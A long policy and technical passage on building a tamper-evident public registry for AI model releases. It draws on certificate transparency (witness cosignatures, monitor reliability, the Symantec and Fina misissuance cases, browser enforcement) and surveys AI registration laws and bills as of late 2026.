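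Suppose that Tarnfield supplies substituted files to 50 customers and 1% of customers send their receipts to the regulator. The chance of detection is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If 6% of customers sent receipts, it would be about 95%, and if all did, even one substituted download would be detected. The formula assumes that customers decide independently and that Tarnfield can't tell who checks. A developer that knows its customers may well know which are careful, and would send them the tested files.

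The regulator might also ignore a report. Treitz and Künnemann sketch a remedy for monitors in which a monitor signs a receipt for what it has seen, so an owner who later finds a false certificate can prove the monitor should have raised the alarm. A customer could ask the regulator for a similar signed receipt for the report.

### Witnesses who sign before anyone relies on the list

Gossip and auditing uncover a split view after someone has relied on it, but a *witness* can stop it earlier. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it signed for each log. The log's operator sends each new checkpoint to the witness with a consistency proof. If the proof succeeds, the witness adds a *cosignature*, which consists of its own signature and the time. Readers reject any checkpoint that lacks enough cosignatures.

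A witness needs to store only one short checkpoint per log. If the operator asks it to sign the regulator's list of eight entries and then the customers' list of eight, an honest witness refuses to sign the second because the top hashes differ. The witness does not read the entries, so it can't check whether they are true.

The operator must therefore get some witnesses to sign one list and some to sign the other. If each list needs signatures from *k* of the *n* witnesses, the operator needs 2*k* signatures in total. When *k* is more than half of *n*, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both lists, which no honest witness does. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of 10, at least five must be dishonest or have lost control of their keys.

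| Witnesses (*n*) | Signatures required (*k*) | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Requiring more witnesses to cosign makes a split view harder, but it also lets a few absent witnesses hold up new entries. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* discusses requiring cosignatures from only 3 of 10 witnesses, which keeps a log running through most failures. The operator could then show one list to three witnesses and another to a different three without any of them cheating. To prevent this, monitors must regularly see cosignatures from at least eight of the ten on the list they see, since any eight witnesses and any three share at least one.

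All of this assumes that readers and monitors rely on the same witnesses. In a 2022 message to the mailing list of Sigsum, a signature-logging project, Niels points out that if the two groups trust entirely separate witnesses, an operator can show each set of witnesses a different list and nobody will notice. He also suggests requiring an operator to commit to a checkpoint before it learns which witness is asking for it.

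Witnesses can also catch an operator that keeps one honest list but goes on showing the regulator an old version of it. The timestamps on the cosignatures reveal that the version is old. Consistency proofs don't, because the old list is the beginning of the new one. Valsorda left the timestamp check out of his software at first, and adding it took 15 lines of code.

### The state of the public witness network

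Running a witness is cheap enough that several organisations offer the service free. The Witness Network keeps a public list of logs that participating witnesses follow. Valsorda added a log for a small directory of encryption keys to the list by submitting the log's public key, a contact address and the expected number of requests. Collecting the cosignatures delays each new checkpoint by less than a second.

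His log requires signatures from two of three witnesses, so, as calculated above, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. One of the three belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also operates the log. Geomys could show two lists without an outside accomplice by having its own witness sign both and sending a different one to each of the other two witnesses. That may be acceptable in a demonstration, but it shows why an operator's own witness shouldn't count towards the number required.

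Google runs another of the three, a test witness. In April 2026, Google warned that nobody should rely on its test witnesses for any purpose. It also ran a more stable witness on a best-effort basis and was still preparing one for full production use.

The number of devices can also overstate the number of independent witnesses. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, an undated article, reports that custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers with open hardware and software. This makes it harder to coerce one office into signing a false list. But TrustFabric, the Google team that developed the devices, is responsible for the whole network, and Transparency.dev counts it as a single *reputational unit*. Someone who doubts TrustFabric should therefore count all 15 devices as one witness.

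Certificate logs have no such check in general use, but two proposals would add one. Merkle Tree Certificates, a draft standard by Benjamin and colleagues, uses *cosigners*, outside parties that sign the state of a CA's log. The browser receives their signatures with the certificate, so it doesn't have to ask anyone about the site it is visiting. The protection this gives will depend on which cosigners browser makers require. Kong and colleagues propose that monitors compare what each log has shown them and jointly sign one result. With 32 monitors, up to eight of them faulty, their prototype could process new certificates faster than they are currently issued worldwide.

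### A registry with few entries and known readers

An AI registry would avoid most of the problems that made gossip impractical on the web. A regulator, a company buying a model and a publisher such as Marlowe Press know how to reach one another. A list of model releases is short enough for all of them to keep in full. Sharing a checkpoint reveals only that its holder consulted the registry. If the regulator published the latest checkpoint every week, any customer could compare it with their own.

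But with gossip alone, a customer would have the wrong files until somebody compared the lists, and busy customers might never do so. Witnesses suit a registry better as the main protection, because a customer's software can check their cosignatures before it loads the model. If there were seven witnesses and the software required five cosignatures, two witnesses could be offline, and a split view would need three dishonest ones. The seven might be regulators in several countries, universities and a publishers' association, provided that neither the operator nor any developer could appoint three of them. The registry would have to set the same seven for everyone.

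Chrome's form of auditing would add little, because a registry that issues inclusion proofs makes no promises of later inclusion that it could break. But it does show that readers should report the whole receipt: the signed entry, the inclusion proof and the checkpoint with its cosignatures. Customers could send these receipts to the regulator as a second check in case too many witnesses were dishonest. Individuals who download open models may not want a government to know which ones they use, so they could rely on the witnesses alone.

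Witnesses handle only hashes, so they would also work for a confidential registry like the one McKernon and colleagues propose. The operator would have to add a long random value to each entry before hashing it, or outsiders could guess likely contents and test them against the hash. Officials in different agencies could then be sure they were reading the same list, even though no outsider could judge its contents.

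None of these protections stops an operator from putting both versions of the Tarn-4 entry in one list, with the tested files as entry 3 and the sold files as entry 9, and directing different readers to different entries. Every proof and cosignature is then genuine, but an inclusion proof doesn't show that no other entry for the same model exists. Valsorda and others are developing a *verifiable index* intended to provide that evidence for long lists. In a registry this small, the regulator can read all nine entries and ask Tarnfield why Tarn-4 appears twice.

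## Who notices a false entry, and what happened when nobody did?

The regulator can spot the second Tarn-4 entry because it contradicts the first, but most false entries contradict nothing else in the list. When a CA certifies an impostor's key, the log accepts the certificate, the inclusion proof succeeds and every honest witness signs the checkpoint. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, an article for designers of such systems, states that "lies can also be recorded in logs". It compares a log to a shop's security cameras, which help to catch a thief in the act only if someone is watching. Otherwise the footage becomes useful after the staff notice that goods are missing.

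### Who can tell that an entry is false

Google's engineers devised the *Claimant Model* to make designers work out in advance who will check the entries. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's log software Trillian, defines four roles:

- A *claimant* makes a claim and signs a *statement* of it.
- A *believer* acts on the claim and would not have done so if it were false.
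- A *verifier* can find out whether the claim is true.
- An *arbiter* hears about false claims from the verifier and can act on them.

The CA that issues a web certificate is the claimant. It claims that it has permission to certify a certain key for a certain domain. The certificate is the statement, and the browser is the believer. Only the domain owner can verify the claim. The browser's maker is the arbiter, since it can stop trusting the CA.

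A claim must be falsifiable, and a reader must be able to work out the claim from the statement alone. "Tarnfield takes safety seriously" would not be falsifiable. If a claim has several parts, each part needs a verifier. *The Claimant Model*, a tutorial by Google TrustFabric, gives the example of an invented phone maker that publishes a software update. The phone maker's own security team can check that the file has the stated hash and that no other update has the same version number, but an outside security company analyses the update for malware.

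The answer to "who can verify this?" varies a great deal among existing logs.

| Log | What an entry claims | Who can tell that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | This CA had permission to certify this key for this domain | The domain owner |
| Go checksum database, for packages in the Go programming language | This version of this package has this hash | Anyone can check that no version has two different hashes |
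| Sigstore, a service for signing software | The owner of this identity made this signature | The owner of the identity |
| Firmware log of USB Armory, a small computer | This source code, compiled with these tools, gives a program with this hash | Anyone who compiles the code |

Anyone can check the Go database because the check compares entries with one another. It shows whether two users could have received different code under the same version number, but not whether the code is safe. With Sigstore, a signature made with a stolen identity looks genuine to everyone except the identity's owner.

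A publisher can also be the verifier of its own entries. Sigsum's *Claimant model* describes a log in which a publisher signs the hashes of its data and only the publisher can confirm that it made a signature. This works against thieves, because the publisher wants to find signatures it never made, but not against a publisher that lies. Tarnfield has good reason to report a stranger's release under its name. If its own training-data declaration is false, however, only Tarnfield can check it.

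### What the logs revealed about Symantec

In mid-September 2015, Google learned that Thawte, a CA owned by the security company Symantec, had prepared a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. It was an *Extended Validation* certificate, for which the CA also checks the applicant's legal identity. SecurityWeek reported that the certificate was found in the logs, where Chrome had required CAs to record all new Extended Validation certificates since the start of the year. Unusually, Google both owned the domain, so it knew the certificate was false, and made the browser, so it could punish the CA.

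Symantec investigated and admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domain owners, five organisations that included Google and Opera. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's engineers then used the logs to find several more questionable certificates in a few minutes. Symantec looked again, and on 12 October it announced a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, as well as 2,458 for domains that had never been registered and so had no owner who could have complained.

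Google concluded that Symantec could not assess the extent of its own problem even after a warning and an audit. It required Symantec to log every certificate issued from 1 June 2016. It also asked for an explanation of why Symantec had missed what outsiders found, and for an independent security audit to establish, among other things, whether staff could have used the testing tool to obtain certificates for keys they controlled.

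The next discovery came from Andrew Ayer of the monitor Cert Spotter, who owned none of the domains. On 19 January 2017, he published about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs, which he had found by searching the logs for the words "test" and "example". Symantec acknowledged in *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017) that 127 of them came from its own systems. CrossCert, a partner company that checked applicants on Symantec's behalf, had issued all 127. Only 31 were still valid, and Symantec revoked those the next day. Ayer could find these certificates without knowing what the domain owners had requested because whoever made them had not tried to hide them, whereas a forger would have left out the word "test".

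Symantec's software flagged the certificates, but CrossCert's managers told their staff to override the flags. The auditors, Ernst & Young's Korean firm, had given CrossCert a clean report for July 2015 to June 2016. That audit could not have covered the 127 certificates, because CrossCert issued them all either before June 2012 or after June 2016. The auditors then told Symantec that CrossCert had also limited the number of issuing systems they could sample, to save money. They had known this but left it out of their report. Anyone could search the logged certificates from any of these years, including those the audit did not cover.

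In March 2017, Google announced that the number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec had let at least four outside parties issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision. Google based its case on this lack of supervision, and its announcement did not mention any attack that used the certificates.

Browser makers could not reject all of Symantec's certificates at once, as they had DigiNotar's. In January 2015, Symantec's certificates had made up more than 30% of all valid ones. Google feared that a sudden ban would break many sites and teach users to click through security warnings. Even a gradual withdrawal angered site owners. One commenter accused Google of hurting "innocent bystanders" to punish Symantec, and another replied that customers should blame the CA that had failed them. Mozilla, which makes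 Firefox, could have acted sooner than Google, but Gerv (2017) pointed out on its mailing list that Firefox would then have been the first browser to reject working sites.

Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (September 2017) set out the final timetable, after Symantec had agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome's developers carried it out.

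| Chrome version | Certificates from Symantec's old systems that Chrome stopped accepting |
|---|---|
| 65 | Those issued after 1 December 2017 |
| 66 (April 2018) | Those issued before 1 June 2016 |
| 70 (October 2018) | All the rest |

The developers considered the certificates issued before June 2016 the riskiest. Symantec had to log every certificate only from that date, so outsiders had seen far fewer of the earlier ones. Three years passed between the first discovery and the last step. Finding false certificates had taken minutes, and most of the delay came from deciding what to do about a CA that so many sites relied on.

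### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

The second case involved Cloudflare, which was better equipped than almost anyone to notice a false entry. It runs certificate logs and a monitor that alerts its customers to new certificates for their domains. It also runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Devices that query this service over an encrypted connection expect a certificate for 1.1.1.1. An impostor with such a certificate could see which sites people look up and send them to the wrong ones.

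Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the history of each. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake while testing its systems. The certificates named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and domains such as test1.hr, most of which nobody had registered. Fina revoked five of them within 33 minutes and four more within six weeks, so someone there probably noticed at least some of the errors. The other three were still valid in September 2025, and the oldest of them dated from May.

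Fina had sent all twelve to the public logs. Cloudflare gave three reasons for missing them:

- Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates that covered an internet address rather than a domain name.
- Even with such alerts, it had not set up good enough filters, and it owned too many names for staff to review every new certificate by hand.
- Because the alerts were so numerous, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

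On 1 September 2025 someone mentioned the certificates on the discussion site Hacker News. The next day Cloudflare received a report through HackerOne, the service it uses to receive reports of security flaws, and its staff misclassified it. They misclassified a second report a day later. About 30 hours after the first report, an email to a public mailing list reached the right team, which replied within 34 minutes. That evening Microsoft told Cloudflare it was blocking the certificates, and by the following morning Fina had revoked the last of them.

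An attacker would have needed the private key for one of the certificates, a victim whose device trusted Fina, and control over the victim's connection. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not trust Fina by default, but Windows did. Fina told Cloudflare that it had kept the keys in its own systems and then destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1 across the internet, but it cannot reliably detect an attacker between a user and its servers.

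Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, but most of the programs that send queries to 1.1.1.1 don't check for logging. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, as a deliberate attacker would have, and those programs would still have accepted them. The case shows that an honest mistake can go unnoticed in a public log for eighteen months, but it is not evidence that logging would have exposed a fraud against these users.

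*Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed the three valid certificates on Mozilla's security mailing list. Within about a day, other readers had added a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle, several for addresses that exist only inside private networks, and some for domain names containing spaces. One reader said a complete list would take a while. Anyone could have found these errors earlier, but Mozilla had never trusted Fina, so the people who watch CAs most closely on Mozilla's behalf had little reason to examine Fina's certificates.

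### How much monitors miss

Most domain owners don't read the logs themselves. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reports that even the smallest adequate set of logs was growing by 28 gigabytes a day in 2018. Owners also can't rely on a log to return all the entries for one domain, because inclusion proofs don't show that the answer is complete. transparency.dev therefore advises verifiers to download every entry. Owners who can't do so rely on public monitors to do it for them.

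Li and colleagues tested five of these monitors in October 2018. They searched each for the certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites and pooled the results, for a total of 382,051 different certificates. The best monitor missed 12.6% of the pool, and the worst, Google's, missed 52.3%. The pool may have been incomplete, since it would not include a certificate that all five missed. Results for less popular sites were much better, and Censys, a search service for internet data, missed 1% or less in each of the four groups ranked below the top 5,000. Popular sites are harder for the monitors to handle because each has hundreds of certificates, and they are also the sites an impostor would most like to imitate.

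Ayer disputes the findings of *Reliability of Monitors* (Kimura, 2023), which reported that Cert Spotter, run by his company SSLMate, missed 47.1%. When a reader asked about the study, he replied that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results. He said they had also counted certificates that no browser would accept, and preliminary versions of certificates whose final versions Cert Spotter did return. He wrote that they had been unable to name one certificate acceptable to browsers that was really missing. Ayer has a business to defend, but the errors he describes are specific, and if he is right about how the researchers matched preliminary and final certificates, the figures for other monitors could be affected as well.

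His objections don't apply to a smaller test in the same study, in which the researchers knew what the monitors should return. They obtained 102 certificates for their own domains and looked for them in the five monitors. Four monitors returned all of them within eight hours. Facebook's was still missing 21 after about four weeks.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, followed six monitors for 52 days in early 2020. They counted certificates that a monitor failed to return at some point separately from those it never returned. The total was 964,050.

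| Monitor | Missing at some point | Never returned |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 80,841 | 0 |
| Google | 95,527 | 19,939 |
| Censys | 206,037 | 3,007 |
| SSLMate | 310,078 | 0 |
| Entrust | 621,520 | 517,837 |
| Facebook | 633,605 | 384,560 |

These numbers support Ayer's view of his own service. When SSLMate failed to return certificates, it was either late or showed the user an error message. Delays still matter, since an attacker needs a false certificate for only a few hours. SSLMate and Google returned almost all of their delayed certificates within two days, and Censys within 15. Entrust, itself a CA, took up to 51 days for some certificates.

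Silent failures are more dangerous. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, but browsers ignore case in domain names. A search for "www.facebook.com" would therefore have missed a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" that browsers would have accepted. An attacker could have used this to hide a false certificate from a domain owner who relied on Entrust alone. Facebook's certificate search omitted some certificates when it split long lists of results into pages. After the researchers reported the fault, Facebook limited results to the 10,000 oldest, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired certificates.

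Other parties check CAs and log operators, but Sun and colleagues found that the system has no procedure for checking monitors. Customers can't easily check them, because a monitor sends no alert whether it has missed a false certificate or found nothing wrong. In Kimura's discussion, another participant suggested that owners rely on their contracts, and said those without a contractual promise of completeness have no grounds for complaint. But an owner can claim for a missed certificate only after finding out about it another way.

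Sun and colleagues propose *watchers*, programs that send the same query to several monitors and compare the answers. A watcher would have exposed the Entrust fault, since the other monitors returned certificates with mixed spelling, but it could not expose a certificate that every monitor had missed. An AI registry's list would be short enough to read in full, so readers would not need to trust a search service.

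### Five conditions for detection

Both cases suggest what must happen for a false entry to lead to a remedy. Suppose a thief steals the signing key of Hesterby, another developer in the invented registry, and uses it to register a tampered model as Kestrel-8.1.

Only someone with *ground truth* can notice a false entry. Hesterby has it because it knows that it never released Kestrel-8.1. Better monitoring does not help when no outsider has ground truth, as with Tarnfield's training-data declaration.

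That party must also receive a *complete feed* of entries. For Hesterby, this includes any entry with a similar name, such as "HESTERBY" or "Hesterby Labs", or the thief could use the trick that worked against Entrust. Completeness also depends on whether people can use unregistered models. If customers' software loads them, a thief has no reason to register the tampered model, just as a forger attacking users of 1.1.1.1 would have had no reason to log a certificate.

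The third requirement is a *filter that leaves few alerts*. Cloudflare's staff had more alerts than they could read, so the company left some turned off. Hesterby can automatically compare each new entry with its own list of releases and alert a person only when an entry doesn't match. A domain owner could do the same only if it kept an accurate list of the certificates it had requested.

Hesterby then needs a way to send reports to someone who can judge them. Cloudflare had a channel for reports, but it failed twice in two days because of how staff sorted the messages. A registry could publish a contact for each developer and a deadline for replies. It could also make the reports public, since the public email was the one that worked.

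The last condition is *someone who can impose a consequence*, called the arbiter in the Claimant Model. Some logs have no arbiter. Sigsum's documentation names no official body and notes only that false claims would damage a publisher's reputation. Hicks cites research on English local government, where the state replaced formal audits with a duty to publish data. Accountability weakened because few citizens had the time or skill to analyse the figures, and those who did could not impose penalties. The same research found that publication can help in countries where official auditors are corrupt, because it lets the public bypass them.

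A weakness at any one of these points can make the others ineffective. If each of the five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, a false entry would lead to a remedy in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). In practice the failures are linked. Cloudflare's poor filters led it to switch off alerts, which left its feed incomplete. Symantec's size made the browser makers slow to act on evidence that was already public.

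## What would make AI developers register?

Hesterby can find the tampered Kestrel-8.1 only if the thief who stole its key has to register it. Logging was once optional for CAs, and it brought them extra work and public scrutiny of their mistakes. They joined because browsers first penalised certificates that lacked signed promises (SCTs) from the logs, and later refused them.

### How browsers made logging compulsory

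Google began with a small group of certificates and a mild penalty.

| Start | Software | Certificates covered | What happened without enough promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Chrome | New Extended Validation certificates | The site worked, but Chrome no longer showed the owner's name in green beside the address |
| June 2016 | Chrome | New Symantec certificates | Chrome could warn visitors away |
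| End of April 2018 | Chrome | All new certificates | A full-page warning |
| October 2018 | Apple's systems | All new certificates | The connection failed |
| February 2025 | Firefox on desktop computers | Certificates from CAs that Mozilla trusts | An error page |
| 2025 to 2026 | Android apps | Those an app meets, if its developer switches the check on (Android 16) or builds the app for Android 17 | The app could not connect |

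The first step applied to Extended Validation certificates, which CAs sold at a premium. Site owners bought them largely for the green name, so they had little reason to buy them from a CA that didn't log them. The second step was a penalty for one CA that had issued false certificates. Google had planned the third for October 2017 but postponed it by six months.

Chrome's rules applied only to certificates issued after a given date, so existing sites kept working, and the older, unlogged certificates expired within a few years. AI models don't expire, so an exemption for models released before a registry began would be permanent. To cover those models, the registry would have to ask developers to register them too.

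Firefox began requiring certificates to be logged almost seven years after Chrome did. By then nearly every CA already logged its certificates, because customers didn't want ones that Chrome rejected. One dominant browser was thus enough to bring in the honest CAs and make their mistakes public. But until 2025, an attacker who knew that a victim used Firefox could have avoided detection by leaving a false certificate out of the logs. To stop deliberate fraud, the victim's own software has to reject unlogged certificates.

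Refusal worked so well partly because a handful of companies make the browsers that almost everyone uses. The check is also automatic, because a browser only counts valid promises and needs no investigation, hearing or judgement about the CA's motives. If there are too few, the site loses its visitors at once, and its owner complains to the CA that sold the certificate. Users also want the protection, because a false certificate harms the person whose browser accepts it, so hardly anyone looks for a browser that skips the check.

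*Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists* (DeBlasio, 2026), written for Chrome's team, describes a drawback of automatic refusal. Other companies' apps had copied Chrome's list of accepted logs without permission and were using it to enforce logging. Whenever Google changed the list, some of those apps risked losing their connections. In January 2026 Google stopped adding logs to the version these apps receive. It then added two dummy logs and published their private keys, so that anyone can produce promises the apps will accept. This keeps the apps running, but a promise from a dummy log is no evidence that a certificate was logged. A registry would face the same problem if software developers freely copied its check, so it would be wise to publish from the start how the check may change.

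### Who could refuse an unregistered model?

AI models have no equivalent of the web browser, which sits between websites and nearly all their users. Whether customers can check a model themselves depends on how the developer supplies it. Tarnfield lets customers download Tarn-4's files, which their software can hash and compare with the registry. Ostrel might instead keep Ostrel Large on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, so its customers would have no files to hash.

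For downloaded models, the closest equivalent to a browser is the software that loads the files. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on groups of servers. Usually, a small program in KServe fetches the model from online storage or a public model site at start-up and passes on whatever arrives. If someone has broken into the storage or pointed the link at a different version, the server runs the wrong model with no warning.

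Some publishers already sign the hashes of a model's files, a practice called *model signing*. NVIDIA does this for the models in its catalogue. But Kliukovkin found that enforcement at the download stage "remains manual", so operators have to arrange the check themselves. Red Hat distributes an add-on that verifies signatures, but only on workloads that the operator has marked for it. The situation resembles the web before 2015, when CAs could log certificates but no browser checked whether they had.

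Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's download program compare the hashes, check the signature against a list of accepted signers, and refuse to start the model if any check fails. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when the paper appeared. Hashing the files as they arrive adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, too little to be an obstacle, while hashing them in a separate pass after the download adds up to 53%.

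The same program could require an inclusion proof from a registry. The thief would then have to register Kestrel-8.1 before anyone's server would run it, and Hesterby would see the entry. This check would protect operators who want the genuine model, but it would do much less to make Tarnfield register. Operators control their own copy of the software, so those who want Tarn-4 will switch the check off if Tarn-4 isn't in the registry. A browser's user almost never wants the impostor's site, but a company may knowingly choose an unregistered model because it is cheap or good.

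Sites that host models could refuse unregistered ones at upload. Hugging Face, the largest, holds more than two million models and already stores a hash for each large file. A developer it turned away would immediately lose the main place where people find its models. But a developer can release a model without the site, as the French company Mistral did in September 2023 when it posted a peer-to-peer download link for its first model. Most uploads are also small variants of other people's models, which no current or proposed law would require anyone to register. The site would have to decide which models the duty covers, and it can't tell from the files how much compute was used in training.

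Cloud companies have more leverage over developers who sell to businesses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each offer a catalogue of other developers' models, and each could decline to list an unregistered one. This would cover models whose files customers never see, such as Ostrel Large. It would not cover a customer who rents a bare server and loads model files that the host doesn't check, or a developer who sells access through its own website.

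Large buyers could write registration into their contracts. McKernon and colleagues propose a duty of this kind for all business customers. A purchasing check happens once, usually by hand, and a developer that fails it loses only that sale. But a government can set conditions for its own purchases without waiting for a law that covers other buyers. Unlike a software check, a contract can also give the customer a claim for breach if Tarnfield warrants that its registry entries are true and one turns out to be false.

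None of these gatekeepers has both the browser's wide reach and users who want the check. Software that loads downloaded models can protect willing users from impostors. Pressure on a developer that would rather not register has to come from the catalogues and buyers it depends on, or from the law.

### Registration laws and bills at the end of 2026

No law in force requires developers to record their model files in a public, tamper-evident log. The table compares two existing laws, a third that takes effect in January, and two American bills.

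| Law or bill | Who registers | What the public can see | Who checks the entry | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, database of high-risk systems | Providers of certain sensitive applications, and public bodies that use them | Most entries, including the provider, the purpose and an outline of the data used | National authorities, after registration | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
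| China, filing of generative AI services | Companies offering the public a service that could influence opinion | Service, company, filing number and date | Internet regulators, before launch | Loss of the filing; in serious cases up to 100,000 yuan |
| New York, RAISE Act | Companies with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | List of companies that have filed | No check specified | $1,000 a day |
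| US Senate bill S. 5061 | Providers of models with dangerous capabilities | Unclear | No general check specified | No fine for failing to register |
| US House, FRONTIER Act | Companies above thresholds for compute, revenue and spending | List of companies that have filed | No check specified | $10,000 a day |

The EU database covers uses of AI, not the models underneath. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would register that product, but the entry need not identify the files of the model inside it. Police and border authorities' systems go into a section that the public can't read. The registration duty applies to the stand-alone systems that the Act lists, not to systems built into products. The rules for the listed systems would have started in August 2026, but an amendment that Cooley identifies as Regulation 2026/1744 delayed them until 2 December 2027, according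 to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Under the 2024 Act, a provider that judges its own listed system harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules must register that decision as well. National authorities can use these entries to choose which exemptions to examine. The entries are among the more useful in any of these schemes, because a rival, a customer or an applicant whom the software rejected may know enough to dispute them. In 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the duty, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep it. Under a separate procedure, developers of the largest general-purpose models notify the Commission, which must publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk.

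China's system comes closest to blocking unregistered AI services before release. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing from services able to shape public opinion, which in practice means most public chatbots. Provincial officials of the Cyberspace Administration review the application and pass it to the national office. The national standard sets pass marks for the assessment. For example, at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 outputs must be acceptable. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so a filing is better evidence that a service has permission to operate than that it is safe. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, and each must display its model's name and filing number to users.

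App stores help to enforce the rule. In the summer of 2023 Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store, telling developers that such services needed a permit. The fine for false documents is at most about $14,000, but an offender also loses the filing and with it the right to operate, which is the stronger deterrent, as loss of access was for CAs.

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing, under the registration section of the state's law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). The filing names the company, its offices, contacts and main owners, but doesn't list any models. The company renews it every two years or when something material changes. If a privately held Tarnfield filed, the public would learn that it had filed but nothing about Tarn-4.

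The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to publish a report on their own website for each new frontier model, with its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The Act doesn't require file hashes, or an outside copy that would reveal later edits. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first false statement about catastrophic risk and up to $3 million for each later one, unless the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Private individuals can't sue under the Act.

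The penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the smallest revenue at which the duty applies. A company that ignored the duty would risk its reputation and its standing with the state more than its money. The office in charge is also new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on its recruitment in September. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

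Only one of the five schemes would create a national register of the frontier models themselves. It is the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026. Within 90 days of becoming law, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a "registry of frontier models that are available to the public". King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this a public registry, but the wording could equally describe a non-public list of publicly available models. The bill also lets NIST decide what each entry contains.

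The bill would require providers to register before releasing a model commercially, but it sets no fine for a missing or false registry entry. Its fine of at least $100,000 a day is for failing to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model 21 days before release. The attorney general would enforce the whole section, including the registration requirement.

It would require NIST to write rules for removing models from the registry, whereas the operator of a transparency log would add an entry recording the removal, so that readers could still see what had been there. Providers could also state in the registry that they had submitted a model to the NSA's testing facility. Outsiders usually can't check what developers say about themselves, but the NSA would know whether this claim was true.

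The bill has little chance of passing for now. Policy Soup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) records that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) listed no co-sponsors and no action beyond its introduction. King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would copy New York's company filing at the federal level, with yearly renewal and ten times the fine. Its stronger provisions are outside the register. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor each year and provide access to unredacted records. They would also have to publish model reports in a format that software can read, "to facilitate verification of model claims", and knowingly making a false report could cost them up to $1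 million for each day it stood. An auditor inside Tarnfield could compare a registry entry with internal files, which Marlowe Press can't do.

### Should registration be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsion is that voluntary lists leave out the people who most need watching. Symantec, for example, logged all its certificates only after Google forced it to. A voluntary AI registry would probably attract the developers with the best records. Buyers could learn little from a missing entry, since the developer might have something to hide or might just not have bothered. If every large developer must register, a missing entry is a breach that anyone can report. Compulsion also spreads the burden of openness evenly, so that careful companies don't bear it while their rivals stay silent.

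Developers object to the burden of registering, and governments have taken the complaint seriously. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law, she wrote that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amended law brought the duties closer to California's. The burden depends on what an entry must contain. Tarnfield's software could hash 48 files and submit a signed release entry in minutes, while a full account of training data or safety tests could occupy a team for weeks. This favours requiring the release entry first and adding the rest only where someone can use it.

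Overlapping laws are a better-founded worry. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the American states with laws on frontier AI. New York allows its office to accept a federal incident report that meets equivalent standards, but the Act has no such arrangement for registration. Regulators could avoid much of the duplication by accepting inclusion proofs from the same log, so that a developer could file once and show the proof to several authorities.

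Secrecy is a harder problem. Certificates contain domain names, so a company that obtains one for a new product's website may reveal the product to anyone reading the logs. Some companies therefore use a single certificate covering all addresses under their domain, which hides the individual names. An AI registry could reduce the problem by letting a developer log only a hash of its entry combined with a random value, then reveal the contents at release. The FRONTIER Act takes a simpler approach, under which a developer that supplies a model confidentially for security reasons could send its report to the government and publish it later.

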